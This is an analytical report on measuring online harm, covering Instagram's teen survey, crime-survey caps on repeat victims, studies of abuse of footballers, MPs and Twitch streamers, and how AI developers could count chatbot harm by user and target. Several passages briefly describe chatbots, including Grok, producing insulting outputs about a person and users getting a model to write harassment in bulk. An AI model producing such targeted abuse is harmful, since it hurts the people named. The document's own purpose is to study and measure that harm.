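Counting users' reports wouldn't solve this problem. Bejar told Meta's leaders in 2021 that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported the content, and that 2% of those got it taken down. That is two people out of every 10,000 with a bad experience. The share of victims who report is probably higher, because bad experiences include things few people would report, such as a crashed app or too many adverts, but reports would still miss most victims.

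### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, responded in 2023 that prevalence and user surveys measure different things and that the company acts on both. Meta has also objected that the survey didn't define unwanted advances precisely.

The survey question about bullying listed five behaviours, such as threats and insults, but the question about unwanted sexual advances gave no examples. One person might have counted a clumsy compliment, and another only an explicit demand. Strangers sent 93.8% of the advances, so some were probably spam from fake accounts.

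Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, went further in a 2025 deposition and called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026). His criticism has some support. The survey's first estimate for unwanted advances among 13- to 15-year-olds was 24.4%, nearly twice the revised 13%. In his email to Meta's leaders, Bejar also reported that 21.8% of that age group had been bullied, while the presentation filed in court lists 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls. Respondents may also have misremembered events from two weeks earlier as happening in the past seven days.

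Sampling error is a much smaller concern. The 240,000 respondents answered five questions each, which gave an average of about 54,500 answers per question. If the respondents were a random sample, that is enough to estimate a share of 11.9% to within about 0.3 percentage points.

Researchers can still detect changes with a vague question if they keep the wording the same. Instagram designed the survey partly as an experiment, comparing ordinary users with a holdout group who didn't receive its safety and wellbeing team's recent changes. The researchers made the sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported less violent content and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worry about data privacy. Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in how people understood them should have roughly cancelled out. Meta could have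 used the same method to test whether a new feature reduced unwanted advances.

Surveys can also cover private messages without anyone at Meta reading them, because they ask recipients what they received. Mosseri said in the deposition that most sexually explicit images came through private messages and that Meta had to consider users' privacy when reviewing them.

Meta continues to cite view prevalence when others count abuse directly. In June 2026, after CCDH reported a surge in abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers, a Meta spokesman replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported that bullying comments in the study rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Both claims could be true, because 24,200 extra comments could easily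 be too few to noticeably change a rate measured across billions of views.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks to children and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. The jurors considered many allegations, including that Meta failed to disclose what it knew about the prevalence of content on teenage suicide, according to Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that publishing view prevalence is itself misleading.

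Bejar wants companies to publish the percentage of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances each quarter. When Meta announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general in August 2026, it promised to regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences (Meta, 2026). An independent auditor will check its compliance every year for five years. The announcement doesn't commit Meta to publishing the results of its evaluations or to counting teenagers instead of views.

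### Repeat victims of crime

Police records have a similar weakness to users' reports, because many victims never go to the police. Governments therefore began asking random samples of the public about crimes they had suffered. The British Crime Survey, now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales, began in 1982.

These surveys soon showed that a few people suffer a large share of crime. In *Once Bitten, Twice Bitten* (1993), Graham Farrell and Ken Pease used the British survey to show that about 4% of people suffered about 44% of the crimes. As with harmful AI responses, some of this concentration would appear by chance even if everyone faced the same risk. But people who have been victims once are more likely to be victims again, sometimes because the first crime makes the next one easier. For example, a burglar who returns to a house already knows how to get in and what is left to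 take.

That makes repeat victims a practical place to start. On the Kirkholt estate in Rochdale, northern England, a 1980s project concentrated on protecting recently burgled homes. Burglaries fell by about three-quarters over three years. The project also replaced coin-fed fuel meters, which burglars often robbed, so protecting recent victims can't explain the whole drop. Still, an estate-wide burglary rate would not have shown which homes to protect.

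### A limit of five

Some victims can't describe every incident separately. When someone reports a run of similar incidents, probably by the same offender, the Crime Survey for England and Wales treats them as a series. Until 2019, its statisticians counted at most five incidents per series. A woman whose partner had attacked her every week for a year would have added five crimes to the national estimate instead of 52.

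In the earlier chatbot example, one person receives all 100 of deployment B's harmful responses. A cap of five would cut B's count to five but leave deployment A's at 100, so the more concentrated harm would look one-twentieth as common.

Sylvia Walby, a British sociologist, argued that the cap hid much of the violence against women. Domestic violence is often repeated because the victim lives with the attacker, while an attack by a stranger is usually a single event, so a cap on repeats removes more domestic violence from the count. If partners attack 1,000 women 20 times each and strangers attack 4,000 men once each, the women suffer 20,000 of the 24,000 attacks, or 83%. With a cap of five attacks per victim, they appear to suffer 5,000 of 9,000, or 56%.

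Walby, Jude Towers and Brian Francis recalculated the estimates without the cap. Violent crime was about 60% higher, and violent crime against women about 70% higher. In *Is Violent Crime Increasing or Decreasing?* (2016), they found that violent crime had begun to rise around 2009 because of domestic violence and violence against women, while the official, capped figures continued to fall.

The statisticians imposed the cap because a few extreme answers can make a national trend erratic. Suppose a survey interviews 35,000 people to represent 45 million adults, so each respondent stands for about 1,300 people. One respondent who reports 60 attacks adds 78,000 to the national total. Seven such respondents one year would add 546,000 attacks, and 13 the next year would add about a million. Violence would seem to have risen sharply, but six more such respondents could easily be due to chance.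 With a cap of five, the same change would add only 39,000.

The cap made the estimates steadier by discarding incidents, which also made them too low, especially for the people who suffered most. The usual defence, that a constant error doesn't matter for a trend, holds only if the number of incidents per victim stays the same. If attackers start attacking the same victims 40 times a year instead of 20, a capped count won't change. Combining several years of interviews would also have reduced the erratic swings without discarding any incidents, but a real change would then have taken longer to appear.

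The Office for National Statistics, which runs the survey, changed its method in January 2019. It now sets a separate cap for each type of crime, at the 98th percentile of the number of incidents that victims report. Crimes that often happen repeatedly to the same person can therefore have a higher cap. The new method counts many incidents that the old rule discarded, while limiting the effect of the most extreme answers.

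A cap at the 98th percentile can still entirely miss repeated harm that is concentrated on 2% of victims or fewer. Suppose 99 victims report one incident each and one victim reports 50. The 98th percentile is one, so a strict cap would reduce the total from 149 to 100 and erase every sign of repetition. If three of the 100 victims had reported 50 incidents each, the 98th percentile would be 50 and the cap would remove nothing.

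A cap on the number of incidents counted per victim doesn't affect victim prevalence, because a person with 50 incidents is one victim either way. Prevalence is therefore steadier than the total number of crimes, but it can't settle the argument between Walby and the statisticians, which is about how much each victim suffers.

### A 2025 survey of American teenagers

The current model for measuring online harm by person is a survey that was not run by a platform. *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between February and December 2025. Participants came from a probability-based panel, which recruits people by random selection instead of letting volunteers sign up. The weighted sample was 482 teenagers from 47 states.

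The teenagers reported what had happened to them in the past four weeks, online and offline, and which of 20 platforms they used. Across both settings, 29.6% had experienced harassment directly and 44.3% had witnessed it. Several harms were far more common online:

| Experience in the past four weeks | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Violent imagery | 10.5% | 1.6% |
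| Content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

This design fixes several weaknesses of the Instagram survey. The offline figures help show whether a problem occurs mainly online or in teenage life generally. Asking the same questions about many services allows readers to compare them, and the company under scrutiny doesn't control whether anyone sees the answers. The results shouldn't be compared directly with Instagram's, though, because they cover four weeks rather than one, which gives more time for something to go wrong. If 13% of teenagers are affected each week, the four-week figure could be anywhere from 13%, if they are the same teenagers every week, to 52%, if they are different ones.

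The sample of 482 interviews is small. By a simple calculation, the margin of error on the 29.6% is about four percentage points either way, and weighting the answers probably widens it. A harm that reached one teenager in 200 would turn up in only two or three interviews. Lee and colleagues can therefore measure common harms well, but not extreme harms that fall on only a few people.

The main figures from these surveys also count a teenager harassed once the same as one harassed every day. Asking how many times each thing happened, without capping the answer at "10+", would show how concentrated the harm was among the victims. Finding the worst cases would take many more respondents. If one teenager in 1,000 suffered at least 50 incidents in a month, a survey would need about 50,000 respondents to find 50 such teenagers. Academic researchers can rarely afford a survey that large, but Instagram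 collected about that many answers to an average question in under two weeks.

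## How research measures harassment campaigns

A moderator who reads the messages in a pile-on one by one may find nothing to remove. Suppose 600 people each reply "shut up" to the same footballer in one evening. A moderator would probably leave any single reply up, and a rule against repeat offenders would stop nobody because each sender wrote only once, even though the footballer received 600 of these replies.

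The accounts in a harassment campaign can look as ordinary as its messages. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) points out that a single account in a campaign may not stand out unless analysts examine it together with its group. Researchers call harassment "networked" when social media connects the people taking part. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (Doerfler, Forte and colleagues, 2021) describes a form that many of its interviewees had experienced, in which one well-connected account incites a mob. That account may post only once.

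### One target in one time window

A better unit for measuring a harassment campaign is one target in one time window, such as everything people sent to one player on one day.

| Count | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | All messages sent to the target | Includes praise and ordinary questions |
| Separate senders | Accounts that sent at least one message | One person can run many accounts |
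| Suddenness | Volume compared with the target's usual volume | Misses abuse at a steady level |
| Abusive share | Abusive messages divided by all messages to the target | Falls when supporters join in |
| Signs of coordination | Identical wording, or accounts acting almost together | People also copy each other unprompted |
| Spread | Attacks on other platforms, by phone or through an employer | No single platform has the data |

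The length of the time window determines which campaigns show up. An attack that lasts 16 seconds barely changes a daily total, while five abusive messages a day for a year never produce a spike. Fixed windows can also split an attack between two windows. If windows run from midnight to midnight, a two-hour attack that starts at a random time has a one-in-12 chance of falling across two days. Overlapping windows can prevent this. If a new 24-hour window starts every 12 hours, any attack of up to 12 hours fits inside at least one. Most messages then fall into two windows, so researchers can't add up the window counts to get a total.

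The amount of coordination researchers find depends on how they identify it. *Attentional DoS* (2026), a study of repeated reposting on X, reports counts of coordination from 6,360 to 12,861 when it uses a threshold measured in minutes, and 84,804 when it uses repetition instead of timing. It recommends measuring at several time scales and publishing the time scale with each count.

Even a well-measured pattern doesn't show that anyone organised it. *Setting the clock* (2026) notes that many accounts sharing the same content within a short time could be a grassroots movement or a manipulation campaign. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) compares the behaviour of each pair of accounts with how independent accounts would behave, which can rule out chance but not a shared reaction to the same news. The person receiving 600 insults may not care whether someone planned them, but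 the platform needs to know because suspensions work against one person running 600 accounts, while a temporary limit on replies works better against 600 angry fans.

### Abuse of Premier League footballers

*Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players in the 2021–22 Premier League* (Vidgen, Chung and colleagues, 2022) counted abuse player by player across a whole league. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, commissioned the study, and most of the researchers worked at the Alan Turing Institute, a British data science and AI institute. They collected tweets sent to 618 players over 165 days, from August 2021 to January 2022. They kept only direct replies to a player and tweets that tagged one, because longer reply chains often drift on to someone else. After they removed tweets that had no text or weren't in English, 2.3 million remained.

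Two of the researchers read a random sample of 2,976 tweets and judged 103 of them (3.5%) abusive. Their broad definition included mocking or belittling a player. None of the 103 contained a threat, and 57% of the whole sample was positive.

The researchers then trained a classifier on about 9,500 labelled tweets, many of which they had selected because earlier versions had trouble classifying them. It flagged 59,871 of the 2.3 million tweets as abusive, or 2.6%. That is probably too low, because the hand-checked sample gives an estimate of 3.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.9% to 4.2%. At 3.5%, about 80,000 of the tweets would be abusive.

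The classifier scored 0.82 out of 1 for quality, but this figure averages its performance on abusive tweets and on harmless ones, which are much easier to classify. Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024), in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, used a version of the same classifier and published separate figures for abusive tweets. About 65% of the tweets it flagged were abusive, and it caught 64% of the abusive ones. In the total count, the harmless tweets it wrongly flags partly offset the abusive ones it misses. These errors may not offset each other for an individual player, for example if the classifier doesn't recognise an insulting nickname that fans use for him.

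| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of tweets flagged as abusive | 2.6% |
| Abusive tweets on an average day | 362 |
| Players who received at least one | 418 of 618 (68%) |
| Players who received at least one on an average day | 47 of 618 (7.6%) |
| Players who received half of all abuse | 12 of 618 (2%) |

The study's summary and Ofcom's *Crossing the line* (2022) both say that 7% of players received abuse every day. Read literally, this means that the same 43 or so players received abuse on all 165 days. The 7% probably refers to the daily average in the researchers' table, which is 47 players who could be different each day.

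According to Ofcom, the twelve most abused players each received an average of 15 abusive tweets a day. Cristiano Ronaldo received about 76 a day (12,520 in total) and Harry Maguire about 54 (8,954 in total), while David de Gea, tenth on the list, received about eight. The average of 15 may also be too low. The ten highest totals add up to 36,529, or 61% of the study's 59,871 abusive tweets, but the study reports that twelve players received only half. The players' totals may count a tweet that tagged several players once for each of them.

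The day with the most abuse had a lower abusive share than average. On 27 August 2021, when Ronaldo's transfer to Manchester United became public, players received 3,961 abusive tweets, 11 times the daily average. But they received 188,769 tweets in total, so only about 2% were abusive. The second peak came on 7 November, after Maguire apologised on Twitter for the team's poor form. The total number of tweets hardly rose that day, but 2,903 of them (10.6%) were abusive. An alarm based on the number of abusive tweets per player per day would have caught both peaks, while one based on total volume would have missed the second and one based on the abusive share would have missed the first.

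Vidgen and colleagues found that a few users accounted for less of the abuse than the researchers had expected. Of the 44,907 users who sent an abusive tweet, 82.3% sent exactly one, and these users sent most of the abuse. Only 788 sent five or more. If Twitter had suspended every sender immediately after their first abusive tweet, it would have prevented 14,964 of the 59,871 abusive tweets, or 25%.

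The researchers also looked for coordination. After Maguire's apology, 69 users sent him the same two-word insult within two hours. The researchers thought people had probably seen the insult and copied it, but they couldn't confirm this.

The study covers one platform and has no data on direct messages, which abusers often use. The researchers also didn't measure how many people saw each tweet or how long it stayed online.

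### Abuse per player and abuse per mention

Famous players attract more attention of every kind, including praise, so a high total of abuse doesn't necessarily mean people are unusually hostile to them. Ronaldo received at least eight times as many tweets as Maguire but only 40% more abuse. Abusive tweets made up 2.2% of what Ronaldo received, below the league average, and 14.9% of what Maguire received.

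The total number of abusive tweets and their share of all tweets a player receives are useful for different decisions. A club deciding whose messages need screening should look at the total, because a player who reads his replies will see about 76 insults a day even if he also receives thousands of compliments. Someone studying what provokes abuse should look at the share. Ciaran Clark, a Newcastle defender who received few tweets in normal weeks, stands out by that measure. About 34% of the tweets he received were abusive, and 78% of that abuse came on the day a referee sent him off. A list of players ranked by total abuse would leave him out, and a five-month average would hide how bad that day was.

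Burke-Moore and colleagues tested how closely abuse follows attention. Among male footballers, the correlation between the ranking by followers and the ranking by abuse was 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match), but among the 50 most abused it dropped to 0.39. Follower count therefore helps predict which players receive abuse at all, but is much less useful for predicting who receives the most. In a statistical model of all footballers, those who received twice as many tweets received about 2.2 times as much abuse, after accounting for followers, posting and gender. Dividing abuse by mentions therefore doesn't completely remove the effect of attention.

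### Politicians and journalists

The same team extended the method to members of parliament and journalists, using 45.5 million tweets sent to 4,602 people between 2021 and 2023.

| Group | Share of tweets that were abusive | Share of people abused in an average week |
|---|---|---|
| Male MPs | 11.4% | 67.0% |
| Female MPs | 9.4% | 65.0% |
| Male journalists | 7.3% | 28.0% |
| Female journalists | 6.8% | 17.2% |
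| Male footballers | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Female footballers | 0.9% | 3.5% |

Nearly all MPs received some abuse, but half of the abuse sent to male MPs went to 2.1% of them, or about eight men.

The paper's title refers to a comparison that holds constant the number of tweets received, followers, posting activity and gender. On that basis, journalists received abuse at nearly 12 times the rate for footballers, and MPs at about 5.5 times, although the table shows that MPs received a higher share of abuse than journalists. The adjusted comparison is a reasonable way to test whether a profession itself attracts hostility, but a poor way to decide who needs help, because an MP who receives more tweets still has to deal with the abuse among them.

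Classifier errors can also distort comparisons between groups. In the adjusted results, male footballers received 2.8 times as much abuse as female footballers. But the classifier caught only 51% of the abuse sent to women, compared with 64% for men, and was less likely to flag harmless tweets to women. Correcting for both error rates would lower the ratio to roughly 1.8. The study also weights every abusive tweet equally, so a threat of violence counts the same as "get a life".

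The timing of abuse also differed sharply. Female footballers received half of their abuse on about three of the 579 days (0.5%). A monthly average for this group would mostly cover days with almost no abuse.

An earlier Amnesty International study covered tweets mentioning 177 women MPs before the 2017 British general election. Diane Abbott, Britain's first Black woman MP, received 45.14% of all the abusive tweets in the six weeks before the vote, according to Stylist's *Report reveals shocking extent of "human rights abuses" against women MPs online*. LabourList's *Diane Abbott received half of all abusive tweets sent to women MPs* (2017) reported that only 5.8% of the tweets mentioning her were abusive. A reader who saw only that rate could not tell that one of the 177 MPs was receiving nearly half of the abuse.

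Amnesty International UK also reports that the 20 minority-ethnic women in the study received 41% of the abusive tweets. Abbott was one of the 20, so her share can't exceed theirs over the same period. The 41% presumably covers the full study, which began in January, while Abbott's 45.14% covers only the final weeks. Reports of a target's share of abuse should therefore include the dates.

Finding the abuse aimed at a journalist may require reading the whole conversation. In *The Chilling*, Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025) analysed replies to women journalists on Twitter as trees, in which each reply branches from the post it answers. They classified each reply as an attack on the journalist, support for her or neither. About a third of the attackers and supporters went on to attack each other, so counting every toxic message in a thread would overstate how many were aimed at the journalist.

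Wang and colleagues found that journalists tended to wait longer before posting again after attacks. This is a correlation, and a journalist might post less for other reasons, such as the end of a big story. But the delay could serve as a measure of damage that doesn't depend on how rude each message was. If 600 mild messages drive someone offline, the data will show the gap in their posting even if a classifier flags none of the messages.

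### Reports from victims

Researchers can also start from people who ask for help. In November 2014 Twitter gave the non-profit Women, Action, and the Media (WAM!) special status to pass on reports of harassment. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) analysed the 811 reports WAM! received in three weeks. Reviewers considered 317 of them genuine, and the rest included false reports and abuse aimed at the reviewers. WAM! passed 161 cases to Twitter, which suspended, warned or deleted the accused account in 55% of them.

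The reports contain details that a sample of tweets would lack. In 29% of the genuine ones, the harassment had started more than three weeks earlier, and 67% of the people reporting had already told Twitter at least once. Some cases crossed several platforms. But the reports can't be used to estimate how common harassment is, because nobody knows how many victims WAM! never heard from. Reporting is unusual even among people who dislike what they see, and in a poll for Ofcom, only 26% of those who came across abuse of a footballer flagged it to the platform or marked it as junk.

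Twitter's evidence rules also affected which harassment counted. Twitter required a link to each tweet and rejected screenshots, so a harasser could post someone's home address, wait for others to copy it and delete the tweet before anyone reviewed it. Matias and colleagues think this explains why Twitter acted less often on reports of published private information than on reports of violent threats. They also found that victims of a pile-on needed a way to report many accounts at once. When a form takes one tweet at a time, the victim has to document each message separately and the reviewer can't see the whole attack.

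Ofcom said in 2022 that Britain's planned online safety law, which Parliament passed in 2023, would not give it a role in complaints about individual posts because there are too many. It would instead examine whether companies design their services safely. A regulator taking this approach could ask whether a platform can detect a sudden rise in abuse of one person, and whether the target can restrict replies or report a group of accounts at once.

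### Finding organised raids

Some campaigns leave a record of their planning. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, users organise "raids" by posting a link to a target, often with the words "you know what to do". *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) compared the timing of comments on YouTube videos with the timing of posts in the 4chan threads that linked to them. When the timing matched, the YouTube comments contained more hate speech, and the same accounts were more likely to comment on several videos.

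Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018), in *You Know What to Do*, used that work to identify raided videos. They counted a video as raided if the time lag between the thread and the comments was less than a day and it received more than 0.0001 hateful comments per second, or about nine a day. Of 1,217 videos, 428 qualified. They then trained classifiers to predict from a video's title, thumbnail and speech whether users would raid it, so that a platform could prepare when someone uploads it. The best version had an AUC of 94%, meaning it would rank a random raided video as riskier than a random video that nobody had raided 94% of the time.

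That result is less useful if raids are rare, because most alarms could be false, as can happen with a detector of worrying chatbot messages. If users raid one new video in 10,000, a classifier that catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every raid it caught. Turning off comments on all the flagged videos would silence many people who were never in danger, especially those who discuss race and politics, since these topics were common in raided videos. Adding moderators would be fairer. The method also learns only from raids announced on 4chan, so it may miss those planned in private.

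Attacks are even harder to predict when attackers act on the spot. In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) found more than 200 posts on 4chan and Twitter inviting strangers to disrupt online meetings. Over 90% of the posts were about meetings already in progress, and most came from insiders, such as students in the class.

Twitch, a livestreaming site, had a wave of "hate raids" in 2021, in which automated accounts flooded a streamer's chat with racist messages. Han, Seering and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Raids on Twitch*, collected 244.7 million chat messages from 9,664 channels over two weeks. They started with a list of suspected bots compiled by Twitch users and found the hateful messages these accounts had sent. They then searched for nearly identical messages from other accounts, and repeated the search until it turned up nothing new. They grouped messages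 into one raid if each came within two minutes of the one before.

One study of raids on Twitch found 2,947 raid messages in 60 raids on 57 channels. The raids made up 0.0012% of all messages but hit 0.6% of channels, a share nearly 500 times as large. Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 bots. Most raids ended within 16 seconds, and most bots sent a single message. Twitch would have seen little reason to act if it had looked only at the per-message rate or a count of repeat offenders.

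Han and colleagues probably undercounted raids. They included only channels averaging at least 100 viewers, to protect the privacy of small communities, but nearly 99% of streams had fewer than 50. Their search would also have missed raids in which unknown accounts posted differently worded messages.

The text of a message didn't reliably show who its target was. Nearly every raid contained anti-Black racism, but only about one in ten of the raided streamers was Black, as far as the researchers could tell. A grader who identified targets only by whom the messages insulted would have missed most of the streamers whose chats the bots flooded.

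One person may also control many of the accounts in an attack. Another study with the main title *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023) includes a description of an attack that was "probably carried out by one person or a coordinated group of people". Counting accounts measures how large the attack looks to the victim, which matters for the harm, but it can greatly overstate how many people took part.

### Interviews

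Doerfler and colleagues interviewed 17 people, mostly academics, who had been harassed because of their public work. Online campaigns had spread into letters, phone calls and demands that a university fire someone. A count of tweets would miss all of this, and for some victims it may be the worst part. The interviews can't show how common such campaigns are, because the researchers found participants through personal contacts and news stories. Senior academics were probably overrepresented.

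People who take part in harassment campaigns often don't think of themselves as harassers. For *The View from the Other Side* (2017), Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman interviewed 13 members of a forum linked to GamerGate, an online movement whose opponents had received death threats. The members insisted that critics had falsely accused them of harassment, which the forum's rules prohibited. The paper distinguishes criticism, insult, public shaming and harassment, and Jhaver and colleagues argue that people disagree about the boundaries between them.

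The best objection to counting pile-ons as harm is that they can be legitimate criticism. If a minister tells a lie and 10,000 people each write once to point it out, the minister receives a sudden flood of negative messages, but that is how public criticism is supposed to work. A platform that limited those messages could protect powerful people from the public. Measuring the share of messages that are abusive helps distinguish the two cases, which is why Vidgen and colleagues labelled criticism separately from abuse. But 10,000 polite corrections could still overwhelm a private person who made one foolish remark. A sensible rule would tolerate more criticism of a minister than of a teenager, and would give targets tools to reduce the messages they receive before the platform removed anyone's post.

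### What carries over to AI systems

An AI developer that already counts harmful outputs by target can also count them over an hour, a day and a month, and compare each count with that person's usual level. As with Ronaldo's transfer, news about a person brings more harmless questions as well as more abusive requests, so the harmful share could fall on the worst day. The developer should therefore set alerts for both the number and the share of harmful outputs.

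In private chats, though, the crowd isn't visible. In the earlier example, none of the 250 users who used a model to target Ana would see the others' requests. Ana would see nothing unless someone sent her the results, and outside researchers couldn't collect the conversations the way they collected tweets. Grok's replies about Will Stancil were an exception because they appeared on a public network. For most chatbots, only the developer could discover the pattern, and it would have to go looking because no victim could report it.

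A developer also can't tell from its logs how much of the abuse reached the target. A user might read an insulting message and delete it, or send it to the target from 30 accounts. Counting outputs would overstate the harm in the first case and understate it in the second. The social network could see the messages arriving but might not know that one person had used a model to write them all.

The number of senders is a weaker signal of harassment when one model can write as many messages as a crowd. The median Twitch raid contained 36 messages. A user could ask a model for 36 insults in a single request, and if the model complied, the harm rate would count one harmful response from one user. A grader would have to count the separate messages in that response to compare it fairly with research on pile-ons. The model could also word each insult differently, so the search for near-identical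 text that Han and colleagues relied on would miss them.

A developer has one advantage over a social network in responding to harassment campaigns. Twitter had to deal with 44,907 separate people who had each abused a footballer, most of them only once. When thousands of people ask one model to abuse the same person, every request passes through the same system, so a temporary limit on requests about that person, like the one Ana needed, would cover them all without the developer having to identify, warn or suspend anyone. The model would have to keep answering ordinary questions about the person. Otherwise, a group of users could stop it from answering any questions about someone by flooding it with abusive requests.

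## Choosing which measures to report

A developer that counted harm by response, session, user and target would still have to decide which figures to publish. A hypothetical month of data shows how much this choice matters.

### One month, seven measures

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 responses in a month, in 50,000 sessions with 10,000 users, and 300 of those outputs are harmful. They fall into three groups of 100, with no user in more than one group:

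- Scattered: 100 users each receive one harmful response, in 100 sessions.
- One user: a single person receives 100 harmful responses in four sessions.
- One outsider: 80 users get the model to write 100 insulting outputs, in 100 sessions, about a woman who has no account. Sixty users do it once and 20 do it twice.

A grader scores severity from 0 to 10. The scattered outputs score 8 each, and the other 200 are mild and score 2 each.

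| Measure | Scattered | One user | One outsider | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Sessions with a harmful output | 100 | 4 | 100 | 204 (0.41%) |
| Users with a harmful output | 100 | 1 | 80 | 181 (1.81%) |
| Harmful outputs per such user | 1 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| Per-user maximum | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Per-target maximum | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
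| Average severity of the 100 worst responses | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Readers of a published report would see only the last column. There, only the per-user maximum shows that one person received 100 harmful responses, and only the per-target maximum shows the harm to the woman who isn't a user. The average of 1.66 harmful outputs per user looks reassuring. The size-biased mean of the per-user counts, 34, would also warn of the harm concentrated on one user, but it would miss the woman because it uses the same per-user data.

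The last row is the CVaR over the worst 0.01% of responses. All 100 responses in that tail come from the scattered group, so the figure would still be 8 if the developer eliminated the other 200 outputs. If all 300 outputs were mild, the figure would be 2 however they were distributed.

The choice of measure also affects what a developer fixes first. Eliminating the harm in any one of the three groups would cut the harm rate by a third. But eliminating the harm to the one user would only reduce the number of sessions with a harmful output from 204 to 200, while eliminating the scattered harm would nearly halve it. A team judged on the per-session figure would therefore have an incentive to help the worst-affected user last.

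### Privacy

Per-user counts require a record that links a person's chats across weeks. Someone could steal that record, or a court could order the developer to hand it over.

The best option is to keep counts instead of conversations. An AI grader could score each response and add one to a counter stored under a random code, which the developer could delete after four weeks. Staff would read a conversation only if the counter passed a set level. Because chat services already store conversations by account so that users can reopen them, the counter adds less risk than it might seem to. But it is still sensitive, because a high count for responses about self-harm reveals something about the person.

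Developers have also built tools for studying chats in bulk. The best-documented is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), one AI model summarises each chat, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few users or too few chats (fewer than 50, for example). A larger model describes each remaining cluster, and another checks the descriptions for private information. Sharma and colleagues used this framework to study Claude conversations, so automated classifiers processed the transcripts and no human reviewed the raw text.

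These protections would hide both kinds of concentrated harm in the example. The one user's four sessions would either form a cluster too small to keep or be absorbed into a larger one. The 100 sessions about the outsider might survive as a cluster, but its description would leave out her name, so it would probably mention insults about private individuals without showing that they all concerned one woman. Annamalai and colleagues also found, in tests on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats, that its summaries could still leak private details despite these protections.

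They argue that only a formal guarantee would be enough. *Urania* (2025) presents a system with such a guarantee, called differential privacy, which releases only keywords that several conversations share. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. For every possible set of results,

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data),

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

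A per-user maximum is hard to publish under this rule because it can depend entirely on one person. Removing that person would lower the maximum in the example from 100 to 2, and the random noise needed to hide such a large change would make the figure useless. The number of users with ten or more harmful outputs is much easier to protect, because removing anyone changes it by at most one. With ε set to 1, a standard method adds noise with an average size of one. That would hide the single victim among 10,000 users. On a service with 10 million users and the same pattern of harm, about 1,000 people would reach the threshold, and an error of one or two wouldn't matter. A developer can therefore use exact maximums internally to find people who need help, and publish a noisy count of users at or above a threshold.

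### Mistaken targets

Spelling variants and shared names can make the count per target too low or too high. Counting three spellings of the outsider's name as three women, with 50, 30 and 20 outputs, would cut the per-target maximum from 100 to 50. Merging two people who share a name could make outputs about both look like a campaign against one person.

Neither mistake matters much if a developer uses the count only to decide which cases to check. Even if a matching system found only 85 of the 100 outputs about the outsider, her count would still be far above anyone else's in the example. A reviewer could read a few dozen of those outputs and catch any false merger before the developer restricted requests about her. Publishing an exact per-target maximum is harder to justify, and a count of targets with at least ten outputs would be less sensitive to small errors.

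Some requests don't name their target. If a user asks for insults about "my sister", the developer can group outputs by the user who asked. This would find one persistent abuser but would miss a group of users targeting the same person.

### Noisy maximums

If the one user in the example closed their account, the per-user maximum would drop from 100 to 2 the next month. This would look like a 98% improvement, even if the developer had changed nothing.

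Maximums also tend to rise with the number of users. If everyone received 100 responses and faced the same 0.03% risk on each, the rise would be slow, with a most likely maximum of two harmful responses among 10,000 users, three among 10 million and four among a billion. The maximum can rise much faster when risks are unequal. Suppose the share of users with at least a given number of harmful responses falls to a quarter each time that number doubles. A service with 1,000 times as many users would then typically have a maximum about 32 times as high (the square root of 1,000), even though it was just as safe for each user.

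A developer can correct for a service's size by reporting the share of users above a fixed threshold, or a per-person CVaR. Both are still noisy on a small service. If on average one user in 10,000 is over the threshold each month, a service with 10,000 users will have nobody over it in about 37% of months, so its developer should combine data from several months.

Another solution is to assess the risk to a hypothetical person who stands in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), mostly does this. The examples for nuclear plants in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) include a child who never leaves the nearest house and a person who eats the greatest plausible quantity of the local food that the plant's discharges affect most.

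A chatbot developer could define a person with epilepsy who sends 200 messages a day in Chinese and often asks about medicine. It could simulate that person's month 1,000 times and publish the average number of harmful replies. This average would not rise with the number of users, and running more simulations would make it more precise. But the method protects only the kinds of people the developer thought of. HSE therefore also checks whether real people fit the profiles. A developer would need its logs to do the same.

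### Gaming

Yu and colleagues warn that fixed safety metrics encourage gaming, and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. Every measure in the table can be gamed. The developer in the example could add 500,000 responses by splitting long harmless answers into shorter ones, which would lower its harm rate from 0.03% to 0.02% without preventing any harm. It could lower the per-user maximum by making users open new accounts. If it had to report users with ten or more harmful responses, it could suspend people at nine, which might cut off someone in distress.

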